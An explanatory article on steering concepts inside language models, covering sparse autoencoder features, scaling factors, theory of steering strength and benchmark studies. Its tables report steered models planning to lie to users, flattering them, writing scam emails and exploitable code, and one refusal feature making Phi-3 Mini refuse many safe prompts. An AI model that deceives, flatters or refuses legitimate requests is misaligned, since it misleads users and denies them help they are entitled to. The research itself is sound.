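# Risks of up-weighting selected concepts in a trained model by steering and regularisation

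## How a concept inside a model is found and turned up

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and no programmer assigns any of them to a concept such as honesty, calm or a particular bridge. Researchers have nevertheless found patterns of activity in trained models that track such concepts, and they can deliberately strengthen a chosen pattern. Up-weighting a concept means increasing its influence on the model's processing. Feature steering does this while the model runs, without changing the weights. Regularisation changes the weights through further training, using an extra term in the quantity that training minimises.

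A company might use steering to make its model weigh honesty more heavily, or stereotypes less, without writing thousands of new training examples. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use it to test whether a pattern of activity represents a particular concept. If a pattern represents a bridge, strengthening it should make the model talk about bridges. Both groups have to choose a scaling factor, which sets how far the model's activity moves. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the intended behaviour does not appear if the factor is too small, and that the model's performance collapses if it is too large.

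### The residual stream and concept directions

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. The model gives each token a list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

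The layers work by addition, so a program can steer the model by adding one more list of numbers halfway through them. The later layers will process the sum like any other input.

A list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, so it has a length and a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace to work on word representations in 2013, high-level concepts correspond to directions in this space. The further the stream extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic, combines this with a second hypothesis, superposition. A model seems to represent far more concepts than its stream has dimensions, which is possible only if the concepts' directions are almost, but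 not exactly, at right angles to one another.

Because the directions are only almost perpendicular, pushing the stream along one also moves it along others. Moving it a distance s along one direction moves it s × cos θ along another, where θ is the angle between the two. With a cosine of 0.05, a push of 50 units towards the first concept is also a push of 2.5 units towards the second. That is small, but there may be millions of other directions, and related ones lie closer together. A push towards the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore also a small push towards related concepts. Templeton and colleagues found directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the one for the bridge, with Lake Tahoe further away and tourist attractions in other countries further still.

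Neither hypothesis is settled. Templeton and colleagues were fairly convinced that the theory is useful in practice, but they acknowledged that it had not been tested much and thought it plausible that some concepts occupy surfaces of several dimensions. If such a surface curves, steering far enough in a straight line will move the model's activations off it.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method needs two sets of texts. To find a direction for code safety, for example, a researcher runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and averages each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

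v = μ₊ − μ₋

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the method to 2023, when researchers subtracted a model's activity on one prompt from its activity on an opposite prompt. Others soon replaced the single pair with averages over many prompts, and by 2025 another group had automated the writing of the prompts. The prompts whose average is subtracted can express the opposite concept or be unrelated text, and the choice affects what the resulting vector captures. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses a variant that averages the activity for each of several emotions, subtracts the mean over all of them and rescales each result to length 1. Steering with these vectors produced the intended emotion in 91% of held-out tests.

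The other method does not require anyone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation fᵢ for each direction, setting negative values to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the stream from those activations:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

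Here x̂ is the rebuilt stream, b a constant and dᵢ the direction that belongs to activation fᵢ. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first part penalises errors in the copy. The second is a regularisation term that penalises activity, so the network learns to use only a few directions at a time. The coefficient λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers call each resulting direction a feature.

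Templeton and colleagues trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the stream, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked.

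A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the label describes when the feature is active and may not describe what happens when someone turns it up. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, the company's researchers see no inherent reason why the contexts that activate a feature should match its effect on the output.

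It is not yet clear which method finds better directions. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts on which feature steering had worked and built difference vectors for the same concepts from one or two examples each. Two of those vectors, for gender bias and agreement, steered the model about as well as the features did. The other five, including those for secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, did not steer it usefully at any factor the researchers tried. But one or two examples give a poor average, and the researchers expected that vectors built from more data might match or beat features. The autoencoder's clear advantage is breadth. Training it takes a lot of compute, but only once, and it then supplies millions of candidate directions, including some for concepts that nobody thought to look for.

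### Adding, clamping and multiplying

With a direction in hand, the plainest intervention is to add a multiple of it to the stream:

h → h + αv

A negative scaling factor α pushes the model away from the concept. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steer by adding a multiple of a feature's direction at every token.

Clamping holds a feature's activation at a set value whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They overwrote one feature's activation in the reconstruction, left the error unchanged, and passed the sum to the later layers. Changing the activation from f to c moves the stream by c − f along the feature's direction. They did this at every token, in both the user's text and the model's.

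Multiplication rescales whatever activation is already there. A feature at f goes to m × f, and a feature at zero stays at zero.

The table shows the three operations for a direction of length 1, on one token where the feature's activation is 0 and another where it is 8.

| Operation | Movement along the direction | Feature at 0 | Feature at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | 10 | rises to 10 | rises to 18 |
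| Clamp at 10 | 10 − f | rises to 10 | rises to 10 |
| Multiply by 3 | 2 × f | stays at 0 | rises to 24 |

Adding a constant to a feature has the same effect as clamping the feature to that constant on any token where the feature is inactive. Since most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most tokens, the two methods differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. This also resolves an apparent inconsistency between two papers. *Evaluating feature steering* describes the technique as adding a constant but refers readers for the details to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which uses clamping.

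Unlike the other methods, multiplying a feature's activation cannot bring a concept into a conversation where the concept plays no part. This would suit a developer who wants honesty to carry more weight only where honesty is at stake. Multiplication also has no built-in upper limit, because the more active a feature already is, the more multiplication raises it. In 2024 Anthropic had not tried multiplication but named it as an option for future work, out of concern that addition may create internal states that are extreme, or "ungrammatical" for the model.

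Regularised training changes the model's weights, whereas steering changes the stream while the model runs. The developer adds a term to the training objective, multiplied by a coefficient, and training adjusts the weights until the main goal and the extra term balance. The term might, for instance, score how strongly the concept registers. With steering, the researcher decides exactly how the stream moves and then observes the effect on later layers. With regularisation, the researcher decides what to reward, and the change of weights that training finds may not be the one the researcher had in mind. Steering also stops when it is switched off, whereas a trained change is part of every copy of the model. The regularisation coefficient has no equivalent in steering, because it sets how much the extra term counts against the main goal, while a steering strength sets how far the stream moves.

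### Why scaling factors from different papers do not compare

The strengths of 0.4 in one paper and 10 in another are in different units, so the second intervention was not necessarily 25 times as strong as the first.

Wang and colleagues measure steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation size at the steered layer over a standard set of prompts. They tried 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4, then tested the 40 most potent at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of a feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use α for a raw coefficient on a vector whose length depends on the distance between the two averages. Anthropic varied a "steering factor" from −20 to 20, called the range arbitrary, and reported a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5.

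Suppose that the typical activation at some layer has length 100. Adding a direction of length 1 at a strength of 0.5, measured as a fraction of that typical length, adds 50 units to the stream. A difference vector of length 4 with a raw coefficient of 50 adds 200 units, twice the typical length of the stream, and little of the original signal is likely to survive. Clamping a feature can add more or less than these methods do. If the feature's highest recorded activation is 3, clamping it at 10 times that maximum adds 30 units on a token where it was inactive, which is less than the 50 units added by the seemingly modest strength of 0.5.

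Converting steering strengths between papers requires the length of the vector, the typical activation size at that layer and, for clamping, the feature's recorded maximum. That maximum depends on the texts in the sample. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the sample contained no conversations in the model's chat format, so the maximum was measured on a different kind of text than the conversations in which the researchers then steered the model.

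Even in a common unit, steering strengths would not be fully comparable, because studies apply the push in different places. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* applies it to the last token of the user's message across ten layers, while Wang and colleagues apply it to every token in a single layer. Templeton and colleagues also report that the strength needed for an interesting effect varies between features. To handle this, Wang and colleagues chose for each feature the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the model's answers were incoherent. This equalises one visible side effect, the damage to coherence, but lets the size of the push vary.

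### *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude

Earlier work had used autoencoders to extract features from very small models. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on 21 May 2024, showed that the method also worked on a model of commercial size. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

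Templeton and colleagues then clamped features to multiples of their recorded maximums to check that each feature's label matched its effect.

| Feature | Clamp | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Internal conflict | 2× | revealed a word it would otherwise have claimed to forget |
| AI assistant | −2× | described itself as a person |
| Code error | 3× | invented an error message for correct code |
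| Code error | −5× | gave the result that faulty code would have produced without its bug |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Unsafe code | 5× | wrote a program with a memory bug that attackers can exploit |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | called a user a genius for "inventing" an old proverb |
| Secrecy | 5× | planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
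| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | identified itself as the bridge |
| Scam emails | 10× | wrote an appeal for $1,000,000 after refusing the same request unsteered |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself |

Every positive value is higher than any the feature reached on ordinary text. The researchers usually had to leave the observed range to get an interesting result. They suspected this was because they changed only one feature, which had to make up for the related features that tend to be active with it in normal operation. If they are right, these tests put the model in a state that its training never produced. They usually set the feature to between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

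The test on hatred clamped the feature at twice the top of that usual range. The model produced a racist tirade, then called its own words hate speech "from a deplorable bot" and said that it should be eliminated from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving, partly for the abuse and partly because the self-criticism suggested to them "an internal conflict of sorts". They stressed that the result does not mean the model would write such things in normal use, and compared the clamp to forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist strongly. The text fits a less dramatic reading equally well, in which the clamp held one feature at an extreme value while the rest of the network computed as usual, including its trained response of condemning racist text. On either reading, the extreme setting produced both the labelled concept and a second behaviour that the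 label does not cover.

Each row of the table is a demonstration on a prompt that the researchers selected, with no success rate over many prompts, and Anthropic later described them as qualitative experiments. The experiments establish that the features have a causal effect on the output, but measurements are needed to show how reliable that effect is and what else changes with it.

Within days, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a 24-hour research demonstration in which anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it told of a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a software developer, posted on his weblog a sample of its cooking instructions, in which the reader wipes away the fog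 and pours warm chocolate over the bridge. The announcement gives no clamp value for the demonstration, so the figure of 10 times the maximum is known to apply only to the paper's experiment.

Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and contrasted it with a hidden instruction to play a part and with fine-tuning on new data. The description is fair in that the engineers changed only one feature out of millions, but most of the model's replies then mentioned the bridge, whether or not it was relevant to the question. Anthropic warned users in its announcement that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. It added that the technique could also change the strength of features for dangerous code, criminal activity and deception.

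## Mathematical analysis: what a larger scaling factor does to the output

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a simplified language model to explain why a concept's intended effect appears at moderate strengths but the output collapses at extreme ones, which Anthropic's clamping experiments had left unexplained. In the simplified model, a single formula gives the probability of every possible next token at every scaling factor. They also proved what happens to a real transformer when the factor becomes very large, and compared their results with the behaviour of eleven trained models.

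### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, each context, meaning the text so far, has its own list of numbers h, and a matrix W converts h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training can set each context's h to whatever values work best. Theorists call this an unconstrained features model. The justification is that a large network is flexible enough to fit almost any training data, so a theory can leave out how the network computes h.

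The training data are also simple. The vocabulary splits into separate sets of equal size, each representing one concept. In one example, the vocabulary has nine letters, and its three concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one concept, such as "aab", but the next token may come from another. Each token has a fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other contexts. The analysis assumes perfect training, meaning that the model's predictions equal the frequencies in the data. This is attainable for data this simple, as the researchers trained such a model to a loss of about 1.3318, and the lowest possible loss is about 1.3317.

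Real text breaks most of these rules. A sentence can be about sadness and medicine at once, and no fixed set of words expresses honesty. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it to isolate the effect of the scaling factor. Their main theorems also rely on weaker assumptions, requiring only that training is perfect and that the target concept's tokens, and no others, are more likely in texts with the concept than in those without it.

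### How steering reweights the next token

A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Steering adds αv to h, which adds α times Wv to the scores. Here v is a difference of averages and W acts linearly, so Wv is the average score in contexts with the target concept minus the average score in contexts without it. In a perfectly trained model, a token's score is the logarithm of its true probability, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the score of token z, where

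M(z) = average of ln p(z | c) over contexts with the concept − average of ln p(z | c) over contexts without it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. A value of 2 means that the token is typically e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely in texts with the concept, and a value of 0 means that the concept makes no difference to it. Adding αM(z) to a score multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM(z)), after which the softmax rescales the total to 1:

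p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (Training that rewards a score and penalises departures from the original model has a matching formula, with the reward in place of M.)

Suppose a developer steers towards sadness and only three words can come next. "Fine" has a probability of 0.90 and M = 0, "sad" has 0.09 and M = 2, and "despairing" has 0.01 and M = 3. At α = 1, the weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × 7.39 ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 × 20.09 ≈ 0.20. Dividing each weight by the total, about 1.77, gives the second row of the table.

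| Scaling factor α | "fine" | "sad" | "despairing" | "sad" and "despairing" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

At α = 2, "sad" is the most likely word. By α = 5, "sad" is less likely than it was without steering, and "despairing" has almost all the probability. Each unit increase in α multiplies the odds of "despairing" against "sad" by e, about 2.7, so "despairing", which starts with one-ninth the probability of "sad", overtakes it at α ≈ 2.2.

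### Why most words rise and then fall

The same thing happens to nearly every token. As α increases, a token's probability changes at the rate

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains as long as its M is above this average. But steering keeps shifting probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average itself rises and overtakes one token after another. In the example it starts at 0.21 and reaches 2 at α ≈ 1.73, which is where "sad" peaks, at 0.52. Only the tokens with the highest M gain at every step, and only those with the lowest lose at every step.

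As the scaling factor grows, tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability before any token inside it. So in some range of factors, the concept's tokens are still becoming more likely while other tokens become less likely, and no single token dominates yet. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest this range is a "sweet spot" for steering, but leave rules for locating it for each prompt to future work.

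The position of the peak depends on the prompt. Suppose a gloomier prompt gives the same three words probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 before steering. The probability of "sad" peaks at α ≈ 0.77. At 1.73, the best factor for the earlier prompt, "despairing" has a probability of 0.58 and "sad" has 0.41. No fixed factor suits both prompts, which is an argument for methods that adjust the factor during generation.

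As the scaling factor grows, the word that comes to dominate the output is the one most distinctive of the concept, which need not be the most intense, although in the example the same word is both. In real models at α = 200, steering towards depression made words such as "despair" and "sadness" likely, and steering towards evil produced "murderous" and "terror". Steering towards lying, however, favoured "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words relate to lying, but a model that produces them more often is not necessarily telling more lies.

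### The target concept grows and other concepts shrink

Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens in a concept gives the probability F of the concept as a whole. For the target concept, F never falls as α increases, even though most of its individual words eventually do. Its rate of growth is

dF/dα = F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

Growth is slow when F is near 0, because steering has little probability to multiply, and when F is near 1, because there is little probability left to gain. The curve is therefore S-shaped. In the last column of the table, the first unit of α adds 39 percentage points, the second adds 42, and the next three add only 9 in total.

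Concepts that nobody steered also change. If such a concept contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest, then at very large factors, positive or negative, the average probability of its tokens changes by

−(1/n) · Σ p(z)

where n is the number of tokens in the concept and the sum runs over them. This is exactly minus the average they started with, so the concept's probability falls to zero. In the text around the theorem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write instead that such a concept returns to its unsteered value, which conflicts with their formula and with the proof. In slides for a talk in February 2026, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the curve as having "a bump shape", which agrees with the theorem.

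Park, Choe and Veitch predicted in 2024 that other concepts would keep a constant probability. Their analysis assumes that concept directions are exactly perpendicular and that the steering vector is the concept's true direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from these assumptions and from a different definition of a concept's probability. They also point out that sampled text can hide the change, because someone reading a few hundred answers would not notice a drop in words that were already too rare to appear in them.

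### The cost in predictive accuracy

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually came next, so a lower value is better. For small α, steering raises it by

ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the unsteered next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts. The cost is small if the steering vector treats all plausible next words much alike, and larger if it favours some of them strongly. In the example the variance is 0.41, so the cost is about 0.20α². The exact figures are 0.0022 at α = 0.1, 0.0092 at 0.2 and 0.36 at 1. Doubling a small factor roughly quadruples the cost, whereas the gain in the concept's probability only doubles. A gentle push is therefore cheap relative to what it achieves.

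Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This follows from the theory's assumption of perfect training, since a model that already predicts as well as possible can only get worse. A model with systematic errors could in principle improve if steering happened to correct them. Cross-entropy also compares the model's predictions with ordinary text, so an assistant that had become more honest than the average web page would score worse on it too.

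Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had found a similar trade-off two years earlier, which qualifies the later paper's description of itself as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength. They assume that the pushes at different layers combine into a change at the last layer that separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. On unrelated questions, they assume that the change acts like random noise on the right and wrong answers. A model's alignment score, which runs from −1 to 1, is then at least

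tanh(k · r + arctanh B₀)

where r is the size of the push, B₀ the score without steering and k a constant. The probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question is at most a quantity that falls with r² near zero and fades as 1/r² for large pushes. Wolf and colleagues estimated k at between 0.1 and 3, so the push needed for a given gain can differ thirtyfold. Their results are bounds and the later ones are exact curves for a simpler model, but both make small pushes efficient and large ones expensive.

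### Where a real transformer ends up

In the simplified model, the cost grows without limit as α increases. In the example, it eventually rises by almost 2.8 for each further unit of α. A real transformer behaves differently because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, and again before converting it into token scores. This normalisation preserves the stream's direction but discards its length.

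After steering, the stream at the end of the network is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Those layers read only normalised input, so R(α) stays below a fixed bound however large α becomes. The term αv has no bound and eventually outweighs the other two. With LN for normalisation, the token scores approach

W · LN(v)

for large positive factors and W · LN(−v) for large negative ones. Neither expression contains h, so the prompt no longer has any influence. The model draws its next token from the same distribution whatever the user has asked, and the cross-entropy levels off.

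If a stream has length 100 and is at right angles to v, then, ignoring R(α), a push of 50 units turns it about 27° towards v, a push of 100 turns it 45°, and a push of 1,000 turns it about 84°, which leaves little of the original direction. The angle depends on the size of the push relative to the stream, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push to the stream's current length at that token. Across seven models, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* found that concepts lie mainly in the angle of the stream, but that its length affects how stable steering is.

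The proof does not depend on how v was found, so it covers a feature direction from a sparse autoencoder as well as a difference of averages. It is also consistent with the endlessly repeated tokens that Templeton and colleagues saw at extreme clamps.

### Tests on trained models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. They built the steering vector for each concept from 500 texts that expressed it and 500 that did not.

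The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared in every model, most clearly when the researchers steered the middle or late layers. In early layers, the tokens that rose often had nothing to do with the concept. At large factors, the tokens with the highest M dominated at the last layer but did not generally do so at intermediate layers. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a factor of zero and levelled off at large factors, as the theory requires.

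The S-shaped curve held less reliably, and the researchers describe the prediction as "more often true than false". They sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every factor, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the answers degenerated. In other cases the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. For evil in the smaller Gemma model, the researchers traced the early rise to the judge, which had counted loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of this rise. The original instruction allowed the judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so useless text can score high at a large factor.

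Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide an independent test. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They varied the scaling factor m together with the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and fitted

ln [p / (1 − p)] = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−κ)

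where p is the probability of an answer that matches the persona, and a, b, γ and κ are constants. The term a · m is what the exponential formula gives for a choice between two answers. Predictions for factors left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour, and the result was the same for a model with 70 billion parameters. In Phi-4-mini, by contrast, steering had no clear effect.

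The prompt and the steering make additive contributions to the log-odds, so a factor that has little effect on a neutral prompt can have a large effect on one that already favours the concept. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%, but it raises 27% to 73%. A developer who tests a factor only on neutral prompts could miss the larger effect.

The fit broke down at larger factors, and the point where this happened differed between personas. Past that point, answers matched the persona only half the time, even after very long prompts. A model whose output no longer depends on the question would be expected to get the same score, because "yes" was the matching answer for half of the statements and "no" for the other half.

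In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect on the concept from the effect on competence. For each question, they took one answer that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities shows which one the model prefers, and their sum measures competence, meaning how readily the model gives a sensible answer of either kind. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the log-odds of the preferred concept rose linearly at first as the factor increased, then flattened. Competence was highest near a factor of zero and declined in both directions. Multiplying a trained change in the weights gave curves of the same shape, so the pattern is not unique to steering.

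Xu and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that normal activations lie near a curved surface and that later layers handle activations away from it badly. A curve derived from this idea explained more than 95% of the variation in most of their measurements. But the curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, so the close fit is weak evidence that such a surface causes the decline.

### Mixed concepts, features and long conversations

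Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave contexts with several concepts to future work, although most practical uses involve such contexts. For example, a medical assistant steered towards calm still needs to convey urgency when a patient describes a heart attack, but the theory cannot represent a prompt in which both concepts matter.

The theorems also do not cover features from sparse autoencoders. In the simplified model, a push along any direction multiplies token probabilities exponentially, so steering with a feature would still make some words more likely and others less likely. However, there is no guarantee that the words made more likely belong to the concept on the feature's label, as there is for a vector constructed as a difference of averages.

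The formula also describes only one next token after a fixed context, but in a conversation each steered word becomes part of the context for the next. After several sad sentences, the unsteered probabilities may have moved from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to roughly 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, so a factor that was right at the start is now too high. In multi-turn tests, *Model vs. User* (2026) found that adding difference vectors kept a model to the intended values better than instructions did, but that in some directions its replies collapsed into repetitive loops. Single-turn tests did not show how behaviour drifted in later turns.

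The number of tokens edited may matter as much as the size of each edit, because the model stores each altered state and every later token attends to it. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Its own experiment added a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. This removed at least 99% of detected expressions of doubt up to the fiftieth paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. The experiment covered long single answers, so it does not show whether sparse edits would stay stable over many turns.

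## Benchmark tests: abilities and stated opinions as the factor rises

The theory implies that a large enough scaling factor must reduce accuracy, but not by how much at the settings a developer would choose. To measure the loss, researchers test the model at each factor on a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark. The most common is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from abstract algebra to law. Taimeskhanov and colleagues consider it a better guide to practical ability than cross-entropy. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Opinion tests use the same format to record which options the model prefers. Any shift in those preferences as the factor rises is an effect of steering, even if the developer did not intend it.

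### Anthropic's study of 29 features

In October 2024, five months after the demonstrations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic published measurements of how steering affects a model. Its researchers selected 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most with labels about bias, ideology or neutrality and a few about other matters, such as Asian food. They steered with each feature at nine factors between −20 and 20. They measured ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests how far a model's answers about people from different social groups follow stereotypes. They also used opinion questions on abortion and immigration written by a language model. Claude 3 Sonnet answered every question ten times, and the researchers took the share of answers for each option as its probability.

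MMLU accuracy was highest at factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers, and results on PubMedQA were similar. Only nine factors were tested, so the upper limit of the range could lie anywhere between 5 and the next factor tested.

Durmus et al. (2024) print some of the text behind these scores in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a factor of 5, it gave a single ending, with "she", and added a comment about women's predominance in nursing. At 12, it dropped the nurse and talked about getting more men into elementary teaching. The answer at 12 is obviously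 broken. The answer at 5 reads well and lies inside the range where ability held, but it had already lost the original's balance between "he" and "she".

### Shifts in bias and opinion inside the range

As the factor rose from −5 to 5, the model's stated opinions changed a lot, though the ability tests showed little damage in that range. The table shows these changes in opinion.

| Feature | What the test measured | Change |
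|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
| Left-wing ideologies | anti-abortion answers | down 47% |
| Political neutrality | anti-abortion answers | from 32% to 50% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | anti-immigration answers | up 3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | anti-immigration answers | from 25% to nearly 0% |
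| Political neutrality | anti-immigration answers | up 24% |
| Gender bias awareness | gender identity bias | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | age bias | up 13% |

Anthropic reports most of these changes as percentages. At least one is in percentage points, because Anthropic describes the fall from 25% to nearly 0% as a decrease of 25%.

Several of the shifts match the features' labels. Others are off-target, and some of these are larger than the intended effects. The anti-abortion feature shifted answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature for immigrants taking jobs, the only one of the 29 features about immigration. Turning up the feature for gender bias awareness increased both gender bias and age bias. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, and notes that the feature's label may be inaccurate.

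The results for political neutrality are harder to interpret. Anthropic takes 50% anti-abortion answers as a sign of neutrality, but a model choosing between two options at random would also score 50%. The stable MMLU scores in this range are evidence against random answering. But a developer who turned up "political neutrality" would make the model's stated views more conservative on both issues. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the model started and what the developer means by balance.

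The study's most encouraging result was that turning up either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias in all nine of BBQ's categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature had reduced overall bias by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature lowered that accuracy slightly. Bias and accuracy would both fall if steering made the model answer "cannot be determined" more often, since that answer is correct only when the text doesn't settle the question.

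Anthropic's researchers note that they tested 29 features out of millions, and that taking ten samples per question left visible noise in the results, particularly near a factor of zero. They add that their method also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it processed the question as well as how it answered. They concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes.

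Opinions also spill over between topics when the model is prompted rather than steered. Durmus et al. gave the unsteered model written instructions about abortion, then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights, and 51% when told to generally oppose abortion. That 35-point gap is larger than the 21.6 points produced by the anti-abortion feature. The model has probably learned from its training text that the two opinions tend to occur together, and both prompting and steering draw on that association. Prompting also had odd effects, with a strongly worded anti-abortion instruction producing fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than a milder one (83%).

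### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The 29 features came from one model and one autoencoder, so the range of −5 to 5 might be specific to them. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to use feature steering to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often. When the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidate features at 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently.

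For the full evaluation, they clamped this feature at 10 and at 12. They compared the results with those of the unsteered model given a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
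| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Wild Guard includes prompts that disguise a harmful request, and XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. GSM8K consists of math word problems that the model solves in writing.

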